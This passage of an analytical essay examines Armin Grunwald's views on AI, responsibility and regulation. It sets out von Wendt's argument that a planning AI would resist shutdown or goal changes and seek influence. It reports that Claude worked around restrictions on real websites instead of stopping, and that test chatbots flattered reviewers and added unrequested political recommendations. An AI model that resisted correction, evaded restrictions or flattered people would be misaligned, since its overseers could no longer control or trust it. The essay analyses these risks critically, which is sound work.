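But an owner's interests now explain less about a system than they used to. They can explain its purpose without explaining everything it does. When programmers wrote every line, at least one person had thought about each instruction, however badly. That is no longer a safe assumption when half a million lines are written in 11 days.

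Companies' interests can also make AI development look as unstoppable as the train. If each company believes that its rivals will go ahead anyway, each has a reason to continue, even if all of them would prefer to slow down. This pressure comes from the companies' own choices, so an agreement or a law could change it. But a single firm or parliament may find development nearly as hard to stop as the determinists say. Grunwald is right that people can choose the direction, but he makes choosing it together sound easier than it is.

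### "It just calculates"

Grunwald argues that part of the fascination with AI comes from describing machines in human terms, such as saying that robots think and plan or that an on-board computer makes life-and-death decisions. In his view, the machines only run calculations that people have set up, and this language gives them a dignity they don't have.

In *Soziale Roboter* he shows that people describe robots in human terms and themselves in machine terms. They call robots colleagues and companions, and they talk about their own nerves as data lines and their memory as a hard disk. His best example is Boomer, a bomb-disposal robot in Iraq. When it "died", the soldiers who had worked with it held an improvised military funeral and gave it two medals. They knew it was a robot, but they were already used to talking and feeling about it as one of the team.

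The warning is useful when a company says that "the algorithm decided" to reject somebody's loan, but it shows very little about what AI can do. A chess program only calculates, and it still wins. People first used the word "calculating" for a human activity too, and "computer" was once a job title. If a system plans how to reach a result and carries out the plan, the consequences are the same whichever verb we use.

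Grunwald also says in the lecture that digital technology cannot debate the meaning of concepts such as justice, devise visionary or utopian futures, or understand with empathy what people mean. In his view, an ethics algorithm would not reflect on the difference between what is and what ought to be, and an automatic judge would miss the essence of law, which is careful weighing to do justice to the individual case, not executing rules. He adds that technology would destroy love, trust, solidarity and poetry if it took them over.

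Much of this is out of date as a list of things AI cannot produce. Language models discuss theories of justice, explain why an "ought" does not follow from an "is", and write utopias on request. They also weigh the circumstances of a case, so Grunwald's remark about executing rules fits older software better. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found that non-expert readers could not reliably tell a model's poems from those of famous poets and tended to rate the model's more highly. Some gaps remain, since METR's staff found models worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but such a gap is weak support for a claim about the essence of humanity.

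The historian Martina Heßler has a more basic objection to such lists, which Hackel and Schöppner (2022) summarise in *Vorwort*, the preface to a collection with essays by both Heßler and Grunwald. She finds it unproductive either to call humans inferior or to list what machines still cannot do, because in both cases people define themselves by comparison with technology. She prefers to study how humans and machines already work together, as when a football referee relies on goal-line technology. Grunwald ought to agree with her, given his own reasoning about cars and card games.

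His more recent answers are partly an improvement. When Frigo asks whether AI could do technology assessment, Grunwald says that it can produce a passable text on the consequences of gene editing, but that this only simulates an assessment. He gives four reasons:

| Grunwald's reason (2026) | How well it holds |
|---|---|
| AI has only data from the past and can only prolong old patterns, while humans can think against the data. | Weak. Humans have no data from the future either, as he always stresses, and a model can write a scenario that breaks with a trend. |
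| AI judges relevance by statistical frequency, while assessors often look for weak signals. | Weak. Users can ask a model to search for rare signals. |
| AI systems are black boxes, so nobody can trace a result back to the input data. | Partly sound. Critics can still check the if-then chains in a report, whoever wrote it. |
| AI does not involve the people affected and can only simulate their participation. | Strong. Better models would not change this. |

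The last reason, unlike the others, does not depend on how well AI performs. If a town wants to know what its residents think of a new waste plant, a model may guess their answers correctly, but the residents will still not have had their say. Part of the 2019 list can be defended in the same way, though Grunwald does not put it like this. A poem is a product whoever makes it, but friendship, solidarity and participation are relationships between particular people, so even a perfect imitation would leave out what people wanted from them.

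### The people who do not welcome it

In Munich Grunwald said that his subject was the people who welcome humans being replaced by AI. He mentioned but set aside the common worry that machines might take control from humans. Yet he named Bostrom, together with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, as a source of the idea of a great singularity in which AI seizes power. Bostrom's best-known book on the subject, *Superintelligence* (2014), is largely a warning, and most of the lecture's arguments do not apply to such warnings.

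Karl von Wendt completed a doctorate on AI in 1988, founded several start-ups and writes novels as Karl Olsberg. In *Artificial intelligence out of control?* (2024), an interview with Reinhard Heil for TATuP, he defines uncontrollable AI as a system that makes decisions automatically and can counter or get around every measure people take to correct or stop it.

Grunwald starts from the familiar difficulty of getting a building contractor to do exactly what the client wants. The client may explain the job badly, the contractor has his own interests, and defects may show up only years later. He argues that these problems are worse with AI, because people understand it less well than they understand each other and cannot take it to court.

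An AI system might pursue a goal and make plans using a model of the world that includes itself. It would not reach that goal if someone switched it off or changed the goal. Preventing both would therefore be a useful intermediate step towards almost any goal, and so would gaining influence. The original goal need not be malicious. Von Wendt cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned that if people leave a variable they care about out of the goal, the system may push that variable to an extreme. Carbon dioxide was such a variable when industrialisation began, because nobody yet knew that it mattered.

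Von Wendt's argument does not depend on AI being conscious or on a low opinion of humans. He thinks it is a mistake to measure AI against people, since an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings. An AI that could not fry an egg might still be dangerous if it were good at planning and at manipulating people. Grunwald's point that AI has no will and "just calculates" therefore does not answer this argument, and neither does the comparison with a spade, because a spade cannot plan.

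Grunwald's point about interests does not refute it either. Heil raised the German commentator Sascha Lobo's suspicion that AI companies like to talk about speculative future risks because it distracts from present ones. Von Wendt answered that he would rather discuss arguments than motives. He is right, because a company can profit from a warning that is correct. Von Wendt also blames human interests, and describes the competition between the big AI firms as a race across a minefield.

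Von Wendt says that the conflict over control follows almost inevitably, but he derives it from a theory about a planner that pursues its goal consistently. Real systems may be less consistent, or their developers may manage to train them to accept correction. In 2024 he conceded that models such as GPT-4 did not yet make and follow long-term plans. That reservation is much weaker now that METR measures time horizons of up to 27 hours. Anthropic (2026), in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal, and working around a restriction falls far short of resisting shutdown. But it is the sort of behaviour one would expect from von Wendt's argument, and it did not require Claude to want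 anything in the human sense.

Grunwald has not answered this argument step by step, but he gave part of a reply in 2026, when he told Frigo that AI does not seize dominance. He said that people hand their own decisions to AI, trust the results and then call it dominant, which makes them guilty rather than victims.

The rest is a reconstruction of how Grunwald could respond. He could accept the danger as one more unintended consequence of technology that works as designed, but insist that people make every choice that leads up to it, such as giving the system a broad goal, connecting it to the internet and letting it act unsupervised. Assessors can examine those choices one by one and set out alternatives. One alternative is von Wendt's own proposal that developers put general AI on hold and build specialised systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Grunwald's rejection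 of trial and error would support such caution, because in *Der unterlegene Mensch* he bases it partly on the possibility of a point of no return.

This is a good reply because it keeps the responsible people in view and gives parliaments something to decide, but it covers only the time before the handover. People can freely make a choice they cannot reverse, and having made it themselves does not give them back control. Towards the end of his lecture, Grunwald assured his audience that digital technology is not a competitor to humans but a means to ends that humans set. This assumes an answer to von Wendt's question, which is whether a sufficiently capable means would remain a means.

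## Responsibility, human control and the regulation of AI

Grunwald does fear one loss of control, which is that people may gradually hand over so much to digital technology that they can no longer take it back. In *Der unterlegene Mensch*, he explains this with Hegel's image of a master whose servant does everything for him. The master forgets how to do the things he needs to live and comes to depend on the servant, until the servant becomes the real master without anyone noticing when the roles changed.

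Grunwald asks whether people are already in this position. They cannot switch off the internet without ruining the world economy, so they have to look after it. Germany has found it hard to give up nuclear power and far harder to give up coal, oil and gas, and he thinks digital dependence goes deeper than either. People long introduced technology by trial and error, hoping for the best and repairing what went wrong, but this works only while repair is possible. Because digitalisation might pass a point of no return, he calls relying on trial and error here grossly negligent.

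This comes close to the precaution urged by people who warn of an AI catastrophe. The danger that Heil and von Wendt discuss, an uncontrolled AI that ends humanity or severely limits its future, would not allow a second attempt either. But the two accounts differ on how people lose control. Von Wendt imagines a capable planner that resists correction, possibly soon after someone builds it. In Grunwald's account, the machine need not resist, because the trouble comes from the combined effect of steps that each make sense to the people who take them. Von Wendt would put general AI on hold, while someone worried about dependence can start by keeping alternatives available, such as a second supplier or a hospital that can still run on paper.

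The image of the servant fits AI poorly, however, because Hegel's servant gains power by having a will and being able to refuse work, and Grunwald denies that AI has a will. People also depend on wells and roads without becoming their servants. The best candidates for the servant's role are the companies that own the AI systems, since they can raise prices, change the terms or withdraw a service. On this reading, the point of no return comes when customers can no longer leave these companies.

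### Who answers for a delegated decision

In his work on responsible innovation, Grunwald treats responsibility as a relation with four parts. Somebody is responsible for something, according to certain norms and relative to what people know about the consequences. The last part matters most with new technology, because it is unfair to blame people for effects nobody could have known about, and just as wrong to excuse those who never tried to find out. Grunwald and Frigo also warn of a "thinning" of responsibility when many actors contribute to the same harm.

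The German Ethics Council, which advises parliament and government, describes a suitable test case in *Humans and Machines* (2023). An Austrian system called AMAS predicts a person's prospects of returning to work. Suppose a caseworker refuses someone a training course because the predicted prospects are poor. The caseworker made the decision, but the agency bought the system, the developer chose the data and a ministry set the budget. They also answer to different norms. The caseworker is supposed to ask what this person needs, while the developer may have promised only a certain accuracy. (Critics said that AMAS put a restrictive fiscal policy ahead of individual need.)

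Knowledge is the hardest part of assigning responsibility. The caseworker does not know why the score is low, and the developer has never met the person. Responsibility therefore thins out both because many people are involved and because none of them knows enough to judge the whole decision. If responsibility depends on knowledge, as Grunwald says, an agency can't make the caseworker answerable without first providing an explanation of the score and enough time to check it.

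The Ethics Council uses a slightly different definition with five parts: who is responsible, to whom, before which authority, for what and under what norm. This includes the person affected, whom Grunwald's definition leaves out. The council leaves knowledge out of its definition but adds separately that anyone assigning responsibility must allow for uncertainty. It concludes that only humans can be responsible, because machines have no intentions. One can accept this conclusion without settling whether machines have intentions, because a jobseeker who has lost a training course gains nothing by blaming a program, which cannot pay compensation or be dismissed.

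### Rules for driverless cars

Grunwald has worked on such problems in two official bodies. Both published their conclusions collectively, so readers can't assume that he wrote any particular sentence.

The first was a commission that Germany's transport minister appointed in 2016, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. Grunwald led its working group on how humans and machines interact. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains 20 rules. Under these rules, the state should license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving. Where an accident is unavoidable, the car must be programmed to accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people. The commission knew this rule was crude, since damaging a road tanker could cause an oil spill, but preferred a workable rule to a perfect one that engineers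 could not yet implement.

The commission found choices between human lives harder. In one of its examples, a car on a hillside road detects children playing ahead. A human driver could go over the cliff or risk killing them. In an automated car, a programmer would have made that choice long before, without knowing the situation. The commission held that nobody can program such decisions beyond ethical dispute. It banned any distinction by age, sex or health, as well as setting one victim off against another.

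Yet the commission also said that programming a car to reduce the overall number of injuries may be justifiable. To resolve the apparent contradiction, it compared such programming to vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who the few will be. The argument works only if the program lowers the risk equally for every road user, which is a demanding condition. For example, a car that steers towards the smaller group protects people who walk in groups more than a lone cyclist. The commission did not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and the car can save only some of them, and it asked for more research.

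It was clearer on liability. As control passes from drivers to machines, accountability passes to manufacturers, operators and the authorities responsible for roads and rules. Manufacturers must keep monitoring the cars they have sold and improve them where they reasonably can. If they have done everything that could reasonably be expected, they are not liable for a death, much as they would not be for one caused by a faulty airbag, though the death remains a wrong.

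Two rules concern the subject of Grunwald's group. It must be clear at every moment whether the driver or the system is in charge, with a record of each handover, and the car should almost never hand control back to the driver abruptly. In an emergency it has to reach a safe state by itself. These rules are a good answer to thin responsibility because they make clear which party is in charge at each moment. They do less against gradual dependence, because a record of who was steering doesn't show when people forgot how to drive. The commission also warned that people lose the skills they need to act for themselves if they stop practising them, and it opposed making automated cars compulsory merely because they are safer.

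### Does delegation widen or narrow what people can do?

The second body was the Ethics Council itself. Grunwald belonged to the working group that drafted its statement of March 2023, which the president of the Bundestag had requested in 2020. The council judges each use of AI by its effect on human "authorship", meaning people's ability to originate their own actions and guide them by principles they have set themselves. Handing a task to a machine can expand authorship, diminish it or replace the human altogether. The council insists on asking whose authorship is affected, because more options for one group can mean fewer for another.

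It applied this test to four fields:

| Field | What AI could add | What it could take away |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Earlier detection of tumours, more time for patients | Doctors' skills and their care in checking results |
| Schools | More effective teaching of knowledge and skills | Skills that pupils or teachers stop practising |
| Public communication | Easier access to information | Users' control over what they see |
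| Public administration | Better evidence for decisions on benefits or child protection | Attention to the individual case |

The council rules out completely replacing people with AI wherever the purpose requires a personal encounter. In other cases it often favours using AI. If careful studies show that an AI application works better than conventional treatment, for example, the council wants all relevant patients to have access to the application. It also wants social media users to be able to switch off the personalised selection of content, and it suggests a public European platform as an alternative to the commercial ones.

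The test is useful as a list of things to look for, but it includes no method for weighing them. If a diagnostic system saves patients but leaves doctors less skilled, authorship has grown for one group and shrunk for the other. The council rightly says that such effects have to be weighed, but disagreement usually begins with how to weigh them.

### The last word

In his comment on the statement, which appeared in English in Euro Security's *KIT expert* (2023), Grunwald said, "We insist that humans continue to have the last word." He was particularly concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over human judgement. He feared it could lead to a creeping loss of autonomy and freedom. This worry resembles Hegel's account of the master who becomes dependent on his servant.

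Because of automation bias, giving officials formal authority to overrule a machine's recommendation is not enough, since they may never use it. The German Ethics Council therefore suggested considering whether officials should have to give reasons for following the recommendation, instead of for departing from it as is usual.

That would certainly make people think, but it could also make decisions worse. Suppose a system gives the right yes-or-no diagnosis in 95 percent of cases and a doctor in 85 percent, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree in 18.5 percent of cases, and the system will be right in 77 percent of those. A doctor who always insisted on her own view would harm patients. She adds most when she has information the system lacks, for example that somebody mixed up two samples. So the last word is much more valuable as a check on plausibility, which the council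 also recommends, than as a way to decide every case again.

The amount of work that AI now does is a bigger problem. The council wants a person at the end of every technical process who is able and obliged to take responsibility for the decision. When Claude ported Bun, it produced almost 49,000 lines a day for a single engineer to supervise, which is more than anyone can read carefully. The engineer could still decide what to test and take responsibility for releasing the result, but could not judge each step. For work on this scale, people have to keep control by choosing the tests, limiting what the system may access or change, and making sure its work can be undone.

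### Neither utopia nor human demise

In the same comment, Grunwald made his clearest public remark on fears of extinction, saying that people should neither have utopian expectations of AI nor fear the demise of humans. He wanted them to consider the ethics of each application and its circumstances carefully, and he saw a lot of potential for better decisions in all four of the council's fields.

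In the same month, more than a thousand experts and executives signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Holger Hoos, a computer scientist who signed it, says in the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI* that the pause was meant for identifying current systems' weaknesses and the rules they need. Grunwald's comment does not mention the letter, and his advice differs from its proposal, since a pause applies to a whole class of models before anyone has chosen a use for them.

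Grunwald draws the contrast too sharply. Someone can check a hospital's diagnostic software carefully and still ask whether a company should train a much more powerful model. Fear of extinction may distract from care in the individual case, but that is no reason to think the danger is small. The contrast is also hard to reconcile with his 2019 book, in which he took the possibility of a point of no return seriously enough to rule out trial and error.

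### What TAB has found

His parliamentary office usually works the way he recommends, one application at a time. An early exception was Albrecht (2023), *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung*, which examined language models, a technology with many uses, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. According to TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag*, the paper was meant to identify which questions politicians and the public should debate, and a Bundestag committee discussed it with experts a few days later. The paper listed help with literature searches, data processing and programming among the benefits for researchers.

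In *Generative AI and parliamentary TA*, Mehler, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) describe two experiments in which TAB tried out AI in its own work. In the first, staff used machine learning to sort more than 1.2 million social media posts and newspaper articles into topics, and generative AI to summarise them. This helped them find gaps in their manual search, though checking for false results took a lot of time. In the second, they set up three chatbots to review a report in the roles of a scientific advisory board, a policy adviser and a panel from society. The chatbots were good at spotting repetition and hype, but they praised too much and sometimes added unrequested political recommendations, which TAB's rules forbid. AI saved time on small tasks such as translation, but not overall on complex ones, because people had to check the output.

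Two other studies each focus on a narrower use of AI. One found that deepfakes, realistic fake images and recordings made with AI, do harm in many areas but can be useful in education and entertainment. It also examined gaps in the law. The other found that analysing staff data in public offices could improve personnel planning, provided that the criteria are transparent and staff councils take part early. TAB (2026) summarises both studies in its activity report. In his editorial for the report, Grunwald writes that the office has also adopted guidelines for its own use of AI.

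In June 2026 the Bundestag's research committee approved the programme for 2026/27, with three large projects and nine shorter studies. According to TAB, the AI projects and studies cover its use in healthcare, its effects on culture and the media, new forms of law-making ("Law as Code"), and the potential and risks of AI agents. The work will run until the end of 2027. If time horizons keep doubling at the pace METR measured, they will grow about 32-fold in that period. The systems described in a study of agents could then be out of use by the time members of parliament read it.

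Technology assessors have long argued about the control dilemma: early on, people can still shape a technology but don't know its consequences, and by the time they do, change has become too expensive. Grunwald replies that real assessment is never simply too early or too late, because it accompanies development and uses the knowledge available at each stage (Grunwald and Frigo). But he concedes that reflection takes time and that development could become so fast that assessment always arrives too late. With AI agents, this has become a practical problem. Short, frequently updated reports would help more than one long report at the end.

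### Good values in the design

One answer to speed would be to get the values right at the start. Engineers have several programmes for this, such as Value-Sensitive Design, Ethics by Design and Privacy by Design, and the Association of German Engineers adopted a guideline along these lines in 1991. Grunwald's doubt about design and his call for monitoring after release apply to all of them. He sees a remnant of technological determinism in the hope that good values will prevent most bad consequences, because that hope assumes that a product's design determines how people will later use it.

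For AI, the doubt is even better founded than Grunwald makes it. His argument relies on inventive users, but a trained model can also surprise its makers when users ask for something ordinary, as Claude's workarounds on real websites show. Some design choices can still firmly limit the consequences. For example, a system without internet access cannot misuse the internet, whatever its users think of. Such choices are the ones to rely on where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

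Monitoring also has a limit, as Grunwald's warning about the point of no return shows. Watching a system in use and correcting it afterwards is a careful form of trial and error, so it helps only while correction is possible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it, but once a model has been published for download, nobody can recall the copies. Most of the assessment of such a model therefore has to happen before its release.

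### A model with no single use

Case-by-case assessment considers what a system is for, who uses it and whom it affects. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to assess. The same model may help a doctor write a letter and a job centre draft refusals. A hidden flaw in the model appears in all its applications at once, and an assessor at the hospital can neither see the training data nor repair the model. Some dangers arise outside any application, such as an agent that escapes from a test environment before the company has sold anything.

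The European Union faced this difficulty when drafting its AI Act, which at first sorted AI systems mainly by their use. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe’s AI policy?* describes how ChatGPT led the EU to rethink this approach, because critics saw that the draft left out general-purpose AI. The final law regulates both uses and models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (August 2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*.

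Lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems, the part of the law closer to Grunwald's approach. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. So Europe can already inspect the model behind a job centre's software, but many of the duties meant for such uses do not apply yet.

Neither kind of assessment can replace the other. An inspector in Brussels may establish that a model rarely invents facts or helps with weapons without knowing whether a caseworker in Karlsruhe has time to check its suggestions. The Ethics Council was more aware of this than Grunwald's short comment suggests. Besides examining four fields, it made ten recommendations that apply to all of them, including one that developers anticipate misuse of technologies with a broad reach. Grunwald's method of if-then statements would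 also work for models. An assessor can examine the statement "If a company gives this model internet access and lets it act unsupervised, then we should expect these risks" before anyone has decided on a use. This requires access to the model and to the developer's test results. The Commission can now demand such access from companies, whereas a parliamentary office like TAB has to ask for it.
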